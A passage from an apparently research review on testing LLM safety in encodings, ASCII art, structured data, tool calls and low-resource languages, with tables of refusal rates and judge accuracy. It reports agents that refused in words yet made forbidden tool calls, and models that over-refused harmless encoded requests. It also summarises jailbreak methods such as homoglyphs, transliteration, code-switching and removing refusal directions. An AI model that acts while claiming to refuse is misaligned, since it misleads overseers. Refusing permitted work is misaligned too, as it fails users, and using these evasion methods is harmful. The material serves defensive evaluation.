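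In both studies, models read drawings better as images than as text, and GPT-5 reached 87.8% on images in the study by Jia and colleagues. An agent that can run code might convert a drawing to an image and view it, so a text-only test could underestimate what the agent can read. Neither benchmark measures refusals. It is unclear whether the weakness that Jiang and colleagues found has grown as models have become better at reading drawings, or whether developers have since trained it away.

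### Tables, trees and nested data

Tables pose a milder version of the same problem. When a table is stored as text, the cells of one column are far apart in the sequence, and the model must count separators to match a cell with its heading. Nested data formats such as JSON require the model to track which brackets are still open. Jia and colleagues found that models that did well on ASCII drawings also tended to do well on questions about tables (a correlation of 0.78). This might reflect a shared skill in reading layout, but models that are stronger overall would do better on both anyway.

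*StrucText-Eval* (Gu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses a program to generate problems in eight formats, including JSON, comma-separated tables, web-style markup and a simple notation for trees. A tree is a set of items that branch out from a single starting point, like folders on a computer. The 29 kinds of task include finding a syntax error, combining two tables and working out how deep an item lies in a tree. Much of the data consists of meaningless strings, so a model cannot easily guess the answer from the content.

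The benchmark has 3,712 standard problems and 2,088 hard ones. The program controls difficulty by varying depth (the number of levels) and width (the number of branches per item). At three levels and three branches, the material for one problem averages more than 100,000 characters. The best open models scored about 75% on the standard problems. On the hard ones, the top score for an open model was 45.8% with a plain prompt and 61.4% with three worked examples, while people scored 92.6%. Accuracy fell as the structures became deeper and wider. All these models date from 2024, and current models, which do a lot of programming, can probably handle much larger structures.

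The scores depended heavily on the prompt. On the hard problems, adding three worked examples raised GPT-4o from 51.1% to 69.5% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 11.2% to 53.0%. Gemini could evidently read far more of this nested data than a tester would have concluded from its first score. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, which compared the wording of each answer with a reference and gave no credit below a similarity of 0.75, so a model that found the right item but described it in a long sentence could score nothing.

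Gu and colleagues attribute the differences between formats largely to how common each one is in training text. Qwen2-72B, for example, scored 85.8% on JSON but 67.1% on Org, an outline format from a programmers' text editor. However, it also scored 86.4% on the tree notation, which the researchers invented. These comparisons are rough because the tasks differ from format to format, but they suggest that a model can read a new notation if it resembles familiar ones. Developers therefore cannot cover every readable structure by listing the formats that appear in pretraining data.

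Yoosuf, Ali and colleagues (2025) found in *StructTransform* that models that reliably refused harmful requests in one structured syntax did not necessarily refuse them in another. They suggest that the better-protected syntax was one that published collections of attacks already included. That would be consistent with a gap in safety training, though they could not inspect the training data of the commercial models they tested.

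### Tool calls

A model that works as an agent acts through tool calls. It writes the name of a function and its inputs, often as JSON, and the surrounding software runs the function and returns the result. Developers train models extensively to do this, so there is seldom any doubt that they can. It is less clear whether a model that has learned to refuse in words also refuses to make the corresponding tool call.

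In February 2026, *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira) tested this with six models. It simulated six settings (pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure), each with four or five mock tools and planted personal data. In seven scenarios per setting, the user sought something the model was not allowed to access, sometimes using a known jailbreak technique. In two more, the user sought permitted data. The user named the tools in half of the runs and described only the goal in the other half.

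The researchers also varied the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation. The neutral version told the model to use its tools to help the user. The safety version also told it to check whether an action was authorized, avoid sensitive personal data unless it had permission, and explain a refusal instead of calling a tool. Another version urged the model to call tools early and often. Including repeats and excluding errors, the researchers had 17,420 usable runs, 13,533 of them on the forbidden scenarios.

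Fixed rules determined whether the model had attempted a forbidden call. Its final reply counted as a refusal if it contained a phrase typical of refusals and revealed none of the planted personal data. The table gives percentages of the runs on forbidden scenarios.

| Model | No forbidden call, neutral | No forbidden call, safety instructions | Refused but made the call, neutral | Refused but made the call, safety instructions |
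|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 21% | 7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 4% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 4% | 7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 8% | 6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 7% | 4% |

Safety instructions helped every model, GPT-5.2 most of all. Even with them, models refused in their reply but still made a forbidden call in 219 runs (about 5%). A tester who read only the replies would have counted those runs as safe. Forbidden calls without such a refusal were much more common. How often a refusal accompanied a forbidden call depended on the model and the instructions. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, 79% of GPT-5.2's refusals (211 of 266) accompanied a forbidden call, compared with 7.2% of Claude's.

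The mismatch is less stark than it sounds, because Cartagena and Teixeira scored the reply that came after all the tool calls had finished. A model might have fetched a record, seen what it contained and then declined to pass it on, in which case the refusal still keeps the contents from the user. A refusal at that stage would come too late if the tool had deleted a file or sent money.

Claude's lead is also open to interpretation. With neutral instructions, it called no tools in 74% of runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek V3.2. Among runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's advantage came mainly from avoiding tools rather than from better judgement. However, making no call is a good response to a request for forbidden data, and a comparison limited to runs with tool calls excludes those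 successes. A better measure would be a harm gap for actions, the rate of tool use on permitted requests minus the rate on forbidden ones.

The model often seems to understand the risk in these failures. A rough keyword classifier labelled 222 of Claude's 254 unsafe runs as cases where the model recognized the risk in its reasoning and went ahead anyway. In one run, the model identified a manipulation attempt, resolved not to cooperate, and then requested the data, reasoning that the access controls would stop it if necessary. Together with the large effect of the system prompt, this suggests a conflict between helping and refusing at least as much as a gap in what safety training covers. Both could contribute if safety training contains few examples where the right response is to make no tool call.

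In one part of the experiment, software outside the model blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from the results. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, although the experiment could have missed a drop of less than about 10 percentage points. With neutral instructions, the share of runs in which a model both made a forbidden call and revealed personal data in its reply fell by 6 to 31 points, depending on the model.

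### The four families compared

None of the studies in this table measured both reading ability and a harm gap in a model that reads the format well.

| Family | Skill needed | Measured ability | Known safety result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | Find groups of characters across token boundaries and convert them | 75.9% of tasks perfect for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Base64Bench*); at least 86 of 87 short messages for three newer models (Tailor and colleagues) | Two small guards blocked at most 2 in 100 prompts in such encodings (Zhang, Feng and colleagues) | Reading: October 2025 and October 2026; safety: September 2026 |
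| ASCII art | Work out which characters line up across lines | 75.6% for GPT-4o with four choices, as text (Luo and colleagues) | Drawings got harmful requests past five older models (Jiang and colleagues) | Reading: December 2025; safety: 2024 |
| Tables, trees and JSON | Match cells to headings and keep track of open levels | 69.5% for GPT-4o on hard problems, with examples (Gu and colleagues) | Refusals in one syntax did not necessarily carry over to another (Yoosuf and colleagues) | Reading: 2024; safety: 2025 |
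| Tool calls | Write a valid call with suitable inputs | No separate score | 219 refusals accompanied forbidden calls despite safety instructions (Cartagena and Teixeira) | February 2026 |

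## How to test safety in an unusual format

Testers usually measure a model's safety in an encoding by sending it harmful requests in that encoding and counting the refusals. A high count may only mean that the model cannot read the encoding or refuses everything written in it, as Llama-3.1-8B did with lookalike letters. Testers should therefore send harmless requests too.

Few testers measure how often a model wrongly treats harmless requests as unsafe when they are written in an unusual format. Zhang and colleagues read eleven papers on attacks that transform the text of a request, along with two widely used benchmarks of excessive refusal. Only one of the thirteen, by Handa and colleagues, reported this rate for transformed text. It reached 40% for one of OpenAI's open models.

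### The six-cell design

Zhang and colleagues took their 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection that pairs them by topic. For example, a harmful request about defamation has a harmless partner on the same topic, so a model that refuses the first and answers the second is unlikely to be reacting to the topic alone. The harmful requests averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74, but adjusting for length changed the results by less than 3 percentage points.

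The researchers sent each harmful and harmless request in three forms: plain text, plain text inside a template that describes it as encoded (the scaffold condition), and encoded text inside the same template. They collected 100 replies for each of the six combinations of request type and form. The main encoding used homoglyphs, which are characters from different alphabets that look almost identical, like the Latin and Cyrillic "a". The harm gap for each form is again the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones.

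Llama-3.1-8B's gap falls from 82 points in plain text to 0 in homoglyphs, while Qwen2.5-7B's falls only from 81 points (92 − 11) to 61 (91 − 30). A benchmark with only harmful requests in homoglyphs would score Llama at 99% and Qwen at 91%, even though Llama's refusals no longer depend on whether a request is harmful.

| Model | Plain text: harmful refused | Plain text: harmless refused | Gap | Homoglyphs: harmful refused | Homoglyphs: harmless refused | Gap |
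|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 82 | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 81 | 91% | 30% | 61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 79 | 93% | 48% | 45 |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 37 | 91% | 63% | 28 |

The refusal rate for harmful requests can be misleading on its own. Mistral's rose from 38% to 91%, which would suggest a large gain in safety if its refusals of harmless requests hadn't risen even more. The gap between its two refusal rates fell by 9 points, which could be due to chance, but the gaps for the other three models fell by too much for that.

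The spread between the highest and lowest of the four models' refusal rates was 8 points on harmful requests written in homoglyphs, compared with 57 points in plain text. Even identical models would differ somewhat on 100 requests. To estimate by how much, the researchers simulated four identical models 20,000 times, setting each request's chance of refusal to the share of real models that had refused it. In this simulation, called the noise null, the typical spread was 4 points, and 95% of spreads were no larger than 7. The real spread of 8 points is therefore barely more than chance would produce, and too small to rank the models. On harmless requests the spread was 69 points, far more than chance would explain.

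Repeating a test on the same model can also give different results. Zhang and colleagues had the models always choose the most likely next token, yet only 12% to 58% of replies were identical across runs, because small rounding differences can change one token and everything after it. The harm gap moved by 1 to 6 points between runs. With 100 requests per cell, they treat differences below about 15 points as unreliable.

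### What the template contributes

The scaffold condition separates the effect of the template from the effect of the letters. The harm gaps below are in percentage points and differ slightly from those above because they come from a separate run.

| Model | Plain text | Template only | Template and homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83 | 16 | −1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82 | 80 | 55 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 80 | 52 | 43 |
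| Mistral-7B | 36 | 48 | 27 |

The template caused most of the shrinkage in Llama's gap but hardly affected Qwen's. It accounts for 28 of the 37 points that Tülu lost, and the remaining 9 could be chance. Mistral's gap seems to have widened with the template and narrowed with the letters, but the widening could be chance.

For Llama and Tülu, a study without the scaffold condition would have reported a weakness in reading homoglyphs that was mostly a reaction to the surrounding wording. The control also has a flaw, since its template describes the text as encoded when it isn't, and a model might react to that contradiction. But it requires only one more set of replies.

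### Checking that the model can read the format

Zhang and colleagues checked reading ability by asking each model to decode and restate the requests. All four models succeeded with 88% to 98% of the harmful requests written in homoglyphs. In two encodings that the models could not read at all, their refusal scores were close to 100% for both harmful and harmless requests.

The check has to cover both harmful and harmless requests, since a model might refuse harmless ones more often just because it reads them less well. The researchers first tested reading only on the harmful requests and added the harmless ones after a reader asked about them. In 15 of 16 combinations of model and encoding, the reading scores for the two kinds of request were within 2 points of each other. The scoring also needs to allow small errors. When the researchers stopped requiring an almost exact copy, 328 results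 changed from "could not decode" to "decoded".

A model may also refuse to decode harmful text that it can read. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) asked five models from 2024 to decode enciphered text without carrying out the instructions in it. One of the ciphers was the Caesar cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly decoded 99% of harmless texts in this cipher, but only 64% of harmful instructions.

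A second score, which gives credit for partly correct text, fell almost as far, from 100% to 65%. Most of the failed answers were therefore far from correct, as one would expect if Claude had declined the task about a third of the time. In Atbash, a cipher that reverses the alphabet, exact decoding fell from 90% to 58%, but the partial score fell only from 98% to 89%, which looks more like small mistakes. The harmless texts also differed from the harmful ones in length and style, so refusal may not explain the whole difference. Testers can reduce the problem by measuring how well the model reads harmless texts that closely match the harmful ones, or by using methods that need no reply from the model.

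### Why one encoding cannot stand in for another

Zhang and colleagues considered seven encodings, but only two passed their checks on more than one model. One was the bold mathematical alphabet, in which Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones. That is a gap of 18 points, while the gap in homoglyphs was zero. Llama could read both formats, so poor reading does not explain the difference.

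The researchers conclude that the lost gap in homoglyphs depends on both the model and the encoding. They did not test why the two encodings differ. One possible reason is that people often use bold Unicode letters as decoration on social media, while text that mixes alphabets is more typical of scams, so Llama may have learned to refuse requests written that way more often. Llama refused almost everything in homoglyphs but failed to refuse 41% of the harmful requests in bold letters, so a tester who tried only homoglyphs would have missed these failures.

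The comparison between these four small open models uses mainly one encoding, and the researchers make no claim about frontier models, which read many more formats and have had different safety training. They also chose their thresholds and encodings using the same 200 requests that produced the results. Their checks were somewhat more likely to reject encodings with large harm gaps, which could make the loss look more typical than it is.

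### Understanding crossed with refusal

Refusal rates also don't show why a model answered a harmful request. It may have missed the harm, or recognized it and helped anyway. *Safety for Whom?* (Han, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases with a benchmark for assistants built into devices such as smart glasses. Each of its 2,902 items combines a short first-person video with a harmful request. In the main tests, the models received the request as speech. Safety training based on text may not cover this kind of input, even though it isn't an encoding.

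The researchers recorded whether each model refused the request. Separately, they asked it to describe what the user wanted to do and who might be harmed, how, and with what result, without asking whether it would help. GPT-4.1 then compared the description with a reference answer. The researchers counted a request as understood if the model identified the intended action and scored at least 3 out of 5 for its description of the harm.

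Each request has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the model understands it and whether the model refuses it. The table shows the percentage of requests with each outcome for five of the nine models. Outcome names in quotation marks come from Han and colleagues.

| Model | Understood and refused ("ideal guard") | Understood but answered ("alignment gap") | Refused without understanding ("reflexive refusal") | Answered without understanding ("comprehension gap") |
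|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 72.9 | 9.9 | 11.2 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.1 | 35.6 | 7.2 | 22.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 30.0 | 17.7 | 15.6 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 13.9 | 33.0 | 9.5 | 43.6 |
| VITA-1.5 | 4.3 | 9.4 | 21.7 | 64.5 |

Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and VITA-1.5 refused similar shares of the requests (23% and 26%), but Qwen had understood the harm in more than half of those it refused, and VITA in only about a sixth. Understanding clearly helps, but across all nine models the refusal rate was still only 50.2% for requests they had understood, compared with 24.4% for the rest.

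All seven open models most often answered without understanding the request. They probably need to get better at recognizing harm before more refusal training would help much. Gemini's unsafe answers came more often after it had understood the request, which suggests a different remedy.

"Understanding" here requires more than reading ability. The smaller Qwen2.5-Omni-3B identified the intended action in 75% of cases but the harm in only 37%. For encoded text, a tester should measure the two separately, because a model can decode every word and still miss the harm. The test may also overstate what a model notices in normal use, since asking about possible harm draws attention to it.

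The benchmark has no harmless requests either, so it cannot measure a harm gap. Its results could therefore lead a reader to mistake blanket refusal for safe behaviour, an error that the six-cell design catches. Llama could read at least 88% of the harmful requests in homoglyphs and refused 99% of them, but it also refused 99% of the harmless requests. If understanding meant only reading the words, nearly all of its replies to the harmful requests would count as "ideal guard" behaviour.

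### Scoring errors

Because these tests produce thousands of replies, researchers usually have another language model, called a judge, label them. Unusual formats make labeling harder, since a model that decodes a request badly may copy it back or answer a different question. Wei and colleagues used a separate label, "unclear", for such replies.

Many other early studies counted any reply without a refusal as a successful attack. One reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce this and got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers. Their alternative, StrongREJECT, scores each reply as

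score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does a reply with nothing specific or convincing in it. A reply rated 0.25 for being specific and 0.5 for being convincing scores 0.375.

The researchers compared this method with human ratings of 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for typical refusal phrases overstated jailbreak success by 0.48 on average, while StrongREJECT overstated it by 0.01. They also found that jailbreaks tended to make models less capable, which helps explain why models gave so many useless answers when they didn't refuse.

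StrongREJECT has performed fairly well in testing. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six scoring methods on two sets of human-labelled replies. StrongREJECT came second on both, agreeing with the human labels for 89.5% and 93.0% of replies. The best method, JADES, splits each request into smaller questions and checks how well the reply answers them. It reached 92.3% and 95.2%, although its developers had also created the first set. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, did worse. On the second set, which contained no refusals, people agreed with only 65% of the successes it reported. Both sets are in English and fairly small.

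Encoded requests can produce replies that don't clearly fit the labels judges use. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, sent 100 encoded harmful requests to Qwen2.5-7B. The main judge found that 99 of the replies were not refusals and that none gave the harmful help. The attack's success rate is therefore 99% if every non-refusal counts as a success, and zero if only harmful help counts. Eight judges counted from 49 to 100 of the same replies as non-refusals. Their labels were refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish, and none of these clearly fits a coherent answer to a wrongly decoded request.

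Zhang and colleagues used a judge with the opposite rule. It counted a reply as a refusal if the reply only repeated the request or was irrelevant to it. Confused replies therefore raised their refusal rates but lowered Bin Safi's. When two other models relabelled a sample of the replies, one classed 63% of the supposed refusals as copying or irrelevance, and the other classed 49% that way.

To limit the problem, Zhang and colleagues recalculated each harm gap without the copied replies and rejected any encoding where this changed the gap too much. Homoglyphs passed easily. But this check does not remove irrelevant replies, so Llama's 99% does not mean 99 explicit refusals. Some of the lost gap may reflect confusion rather than caution.

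Small judges can make the opposite mistake and miss harmful answers. Bin Safi had eight models judge 900 replies from Google's Gemma 3. Llama-3.1-8B labelled none of them as compliance, while Claude Opus 5 labelled 179. Yet Llama agreed with the main judge on 78% of the replies, because most were clear refusals. Llama and other small judges tended to label harmful answers as evasive, especially answers written as fiction or history. Bin Safi recommends reporting compliance alongside non-refusal and publishing the number of replies under each label, so that a zero for compliance is easy to notice.

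Refusals are easier to judge than harmful help. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) translated parts of harmful English requests into Chinese or Spanish and had people check 185 of the models' replies. The main judge agreed with the people about refusal in 182 cases and about unsafe help in 178. Agreement about unsafe help was high partly because only 15 of the replies were unsafe. The judge found 14 of these but also called 6 safe replies unsafe, so 30% of the replies it called unsafe were safe.

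In an earlier pilot, switching to another judge raised the overall rate of unsafe help from 6.4% to 17.4%, but the main difference between conditions changed only from 11.5 to 9.9 points. Comparisons between conditions scored by the same judge are therefore more trustworthy than the rates themselves. Comparisons between studies are even less reliable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates compare unlike things. Empty replies can also distort results, so Zhou and colleagues treated them as missing. Counting ten of them as non-refusals would have inflated two of their results by 1.0 and 1.5 points.

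### The trouble with keeping only understood requests

The format affects which requests a model can read. If testers drop the requests it could not read and calculate refusal rates from the rest, the remaining set may differ from the original one. Statisticians call this conditioning on a post-treatment variable.

Suppose a test has 50 blunt harmful requests and 50 subtle ones. In plain text, a model refuses 90% of the blunt ones and 50% of the subtle ones, or 70% overall. In a cipher, it can read only 40 of the blunt requests and 10 of the subtle ones. If it refuses the same share of each kind that it can read, it refuses 36 + 5 = 41 of those 50 requests, or 82%. The model seems more cautious in the cipher only because most of the requests it can read are blunt.

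Comparing the same requests in both formats removes this error, but the result applies only to requests that are easy to read. Zhou and colleagues made such a comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across all prompts, the model refused more often when they translated the words asking for help, such as "write a script", than when they translated the harmful content, by 5.3 points in both Spanish and Chinese. Gemini correctly restated both parts of the request for 70% of the prompts. When the researchers kept only requests it had understood in both versions, the difference became 4.6 points in Spanish and 6.0 in Chinese. They treat these figures as a check on the main result rather than a replacement for it.

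The bias can be worse if a model refuses to decode harmful text, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet seems to have done. A tester who counts those refusals as failures to read will discard requests in which the model recognized the harm, making the model look less safe than it is. It is better to report refusal rates for all requests alongside reading ability, and to use the restricted set only as an extra check.

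## Whether models fail to understand rare scripts and languages or fail to act on them

Most safety training uses English text, so one would expect models to be less safe in low-resource languages, which have little text on the web. Early tests supported this. On MultiJail, a 2023 benchmark of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages, models of that time gave unsafe answers about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Results for newer models vary much more.

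### How uneven the language effect is

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran MultiJail on 61 configurations of Grok, GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models. A configuration is one model at one sampling setting, which controls how random its replies are. The researchers collected ten replies to each prompt, 1.9 million in total. Twenty-two configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages: all 16 from Grok, all 4 from DeepSeek and 2 of the 5 from Claude. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

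The count overstates how common this reversal is, because most models appear at several settings. DeepSeek's models gave unsafe answers only about 3% of the time, so a reversal there makes little practical difference. On a second benchmark, 22 of 53 configurations showed the reversal, but this time eight of them were GPT configurations and there were eight fewer Grok ones. The effect therefore seems to depend on the prompts as well as the model.

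Grok might have seemed safer in Bengali because it didn't understand the prompts. The researchers had another model look for signs of this and found them in only 2.2% of Grok's responses. After they corrected for those responses, Grok's rate of unsafe answers was still 6 to 9 percentage points higher in English than in any low-resource language.

To separate the possible causes of an unsafe answer, they borrowed a statistical model from educational testing. It gives the probability that model j responds safely to prompt i in language L as

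σ(α_i [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

where σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The model's general safety is θ, and δ adjusts it for the language. On the other side, β is how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English, γ is the extra difficulty of the language, and τ is any difficulty left over for that prompt in that language. The factor α sets how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

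The leftover difficulty, τ, tended to be high for prompts about physical harm, such as theft and weapons, and in lower-resource languages. Translation quality explained only about 1% of its variation, although some of the most extreme values came from badly mistranslated prompts. A single safety score for Swahili or Bengali would hide these differences. However, the analysis uses only a safe-or-unsafe verdict for each response, so it cannot show whether a model misread a prompt or understood it and helped anyway.

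Other recent results are mixed. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated the MultiJail test on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026 and found that the gap between high-resource and low-resource languages had largely closed for frontier models, and was close to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English and only 35% to 55% in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. Faruna used only 14 prompts, so each one moves a refusal rate by about 7 points, but the drop is still large. The low-resource languages in MultiJail are Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which all have tens of millions of speakers, and its prompts have been public for years. Developers may have improved safety in the languages that benchmarks cover but not in smaller ones.

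### Translation, mixed languages and changes of script

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, varied both the language and how they used it. For each of 385 harmful prompts, they wrote a harmless partner by replacing the harmful phrases. They put every prompt into 18 languages by ordinary translation, repeated machine translation, code-switching and transliteration. Their code-switched prompts stay in English except for the words that distinguish the harmful version from the harmless one. Their transliterated prompts are full translations written in a different alphabet, such as Korean in Latin letters.

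Translation, transliteration and code-switching exposed different weaknesses in the three small open models tested. When prompts were translated, the models refused less often in rarer languages. Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse about 8% of the harmful prompts in the highest-resource languages and more than 70% in the lower two of four resource groups. Transliteration also affected well-covered languages. Llama failed to refuse 97% of Chinese prompts and 99% of Korean prompts when they were written in Latin letters. Code-switching had some effect in every group of languages. When Yoruba words were mixed into English sentences, Llama failed to refuse 82% of the prompts.

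In these figures, every reply that isn't a refusal counts as a successful attack. Ifebi and colleagues removed replies that were garbled, very short or in the wrong language, but their filter keeps fluent replies that are off topic. One result also suggests a problem with the prompts or the scoring. Yoruba already uses the Latin alphabet, so romanizing it should change little, but Qwen2.5-7B failed to refuse 75% of the ordinary Yoruba translations and 0% of the romanized ones.

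### Four explanations

Researchers have offered four main explanations for why models refuse less often when a request is put into a different language or script. The table summarizes the different predictions these explanations make for a model that fails to refuse a harmful request.

| Explanation | Can the model recover the meaning if asked? | Expected reply | Sign of harm in the model's internal activity |
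|---|---|---|---|
| Safety is tied to the familiar script or language | Yes | A relevant, harmful answer | Possibly absent |
| The model cannot read the text | No | Off topic or garbled | Absent |
| The model can recover the meaning but doesn't use it when replying | Yes | Off topic | Weak or late |
| The model represents the harm but doesn't turn this into a refusal | Yes | A relevant, harmful answer | Present |

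The right fix depends on which explanation is true. Adding safety examples in more scripts should help if the model's safe behavior is tied to the script, but will do little if the model cannot read the text. In the latter case, the failure is not mismatched generalization. The explanation can also differ between models, or between languages for the same model.

### Testing whether a model can recover the meaning

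A refusal usually suggests that the model understood the request. A tester who judges understanding from replies will therefore find that models mostly refuse requests they understand, partly because the tester counts refusals as evidence of understanding. Bin Safi (2026), in *Recoverable but Unused*, avoided this problem with two tests in which the model never replies to the request.

The study tested ten open models of 1 to 27 billion parameters on requests rewritten in Arabizi, ITRANS and Leetspeak. Arabizi is Arabic as people type it in Latin letters, often with digits for sounds that the Latin alphabet lacks. It has no single standard, so a model has to learn it from examples, and poor results might only mean it saw too few. ITRANS is a fixed scheme for converting Hindi's Devanagari script into keyboard characters, so a model that knows the script could in principle work out the conversion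 without having to learn it from examples. Leetspeak is English with digits in place of some letters, so a failure cannot come from not knowing the language.

Bin Safi gave each model 200 harmful requests in each of the six written forms and had Gemini 2.5 Flash label the 12,000 replies. The table shows the average percentages for the ten models before and after each rewriting. The remaining replies, at most 5.5%, were unusable.

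| Rewriting | Refused, original | Refused, rewritten | On topic, original | On topic, rewritten | Off topic, original | Off topic, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic to Arabizi | 93.2 | 25.4 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 64.2 |
| Hindi to ITRANS | 92.5 | 31.8 | 5.8 | 8.7 | 1.4 | 57.5 |
| English to Leetspeak | 98.0 | 47.8 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 51.8 |

Refusals fell sharply, but relevant answers did not replace them. In Arabizi, the share of on-topic replies was slightly lower than in Arabic. A second judge found specific, usable harmful content in 116 of the 12,000 replies, or 1.0%. That average includes the ordinary scripts, where models mostly refused, but the share did not exceed 4.5% for any model in any rewriting. The replies stopped after 96 tokens, which might have cut off harmful details. When Bin Safi allowed 256 tokens in a smaller test of the rewritten requests, the share was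 1.5%.

Llama-3.1-8B refused only 9% of the ITRANS requests. By the usual count, the other 91% were successful attacks, but only about 25% of the replies were on topic. In their benchmark, Ifebi and colleagues reported a 99% success rate for romanized Hindi against the same model, and many of those successes may also have been irrelevant replies.

In one of the reading tests, the model sees a rewritten request and four possible meanings in the ordinary script. The wrong options are similar requests with many of the same words. The tester reads the probabilities that the model assigns to the four answer letters, so the model cannot refuse. Small models often favour a particular letter, so each request appears four times, with the right answer in a different place each time. A control checks that the model can handle the question format by making the right option an exact copy of the text.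 Six of the 18 combinations of model and rewriting failed this check, and Bin Safi left them out.

In the other test, the model converts the rewritten request into its ordinary script, and the result is compared with the known original. Five of six models scored above 97% on ITRANS. A high score alone does not prove that a model understands the request, since it could convert the text sound by sound.

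In the multiple-choice test, Qwen3-4B picked the right meaning for Arabizi requests 78.5% of the time. When it had to respond to such requests, it refused 5% and gave an on-topic answer to about 1%. Across the 12 valid combinations, the score for recovering the meaning was 22.0 to 80.5 points higher than the share of replies that either refused or answered the request.

Part of that difference could come from models matching sounds between the Arabizi text and the Arabic options. A stricter version gave the options in English, and Qwen3-4B's score fell to 56.5%. The scores also include lucky guesses. If the model picked at random among the four options when it didn't know the answer, a score of 56.5% means it knew about 42% of the answers, which is still far more than the 6% of requests it engaged with. The smallest gap for any combination in the English version was 15 points, and correcting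 for guessing could remove most or all of it.

Identifying a request's meaning did not reliably lead models to refuse it either. They refused 18.0% of the requests whose meaning they had identified and 8.1% of the others. Of the four explanations, the results best fit the one in which a model can identify the meaning but doesn't use it when it replies. If safety were simply tied to the script, we would expect many more relevant, harmful answers.

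However, this explanation is not sharply distinct from poor reading. Choosing among four meanings is easier than reading without help, because the options show what the text might be about, so a model might read well enough to recognize the right option but not well enough to reply sensibly. Models that engaged more often with harmless Arabizi requests also refused more of the harmful ones (a correlation of 0.96 across the ten models), which suggests that everyday reading ability matters a great deal. But refusals increased in 11 of 15 cases when models first decoded the request themselves, so they could often find the meaning without options.

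Gemma-3-27B, the largest model, engaged with 88% of the Arabizi requests. It refused 74% of all Arabizi requests, compared with 97% in Arabic, and gave on-topic answers to the other 14%, the highest share of any model in Arabizi. Specific harmful content appeared in 4.0% of its Arabizi replies. Because this model reads Arabizi well, the missing refusals look more like a safety problem than a reading problem, and the same problem may appear in other models as their reading improves.

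### Probes and refusal directions

Another way to compare the explanations is to look for information about harm inside the model. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, for every token. This list is called an activation. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations, for example to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. If the probe works on new prompts, the activations contain information that distinguishes the two groups. However, the model may not use that information, and the information may concern something that happens to accompany harm in the data rather than harm itself.

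Probes also need controls, because with thousands of numbers for each prompt they can fit almost any set of labels. In *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), probes for politically sensitive prompts reached 100% accuracy, but so did probes trained on shuffled labels. The results differed only on a category of topics left out of training, where the real probes still scored 91% to 100% and the others fell to chance.

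A refusal direction is a simpler tool. At one layer, researchers average the activations for harmful prompts and subtract the average for harmless ones:

d = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

The result is a direction d in activation space. A new prompt with activation h has the score h · d, which measures how far the prompt lies in the harmful direction. Researchers can also add d to a model's activations, or remove it, while the model runs. If the model stops refusing when they remove d, then d helps cause refusals. Some researchers call d a harmfulness direction because they build it from harmful and harmless prompts, while others use "refusal" only for a direction built from the model's behaviour.

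*Refusal Direction is Universal* (2025) tested harmful prompts in 14 languages and reported that a refusal direction found with English prompts also controls refusals in other languages. If so, safety training in English produces a mechanism that prompts in other languages can trigger, which leaves open why prompts in some languages don't.

### Harm that remains detectable

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, extended those prompts to 23 languages and tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. They refused a fairly low 9.8% of harmless prompts in the low-resource languages, so the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts was about 34 points there, compared with about 87 in high-resource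 languages.

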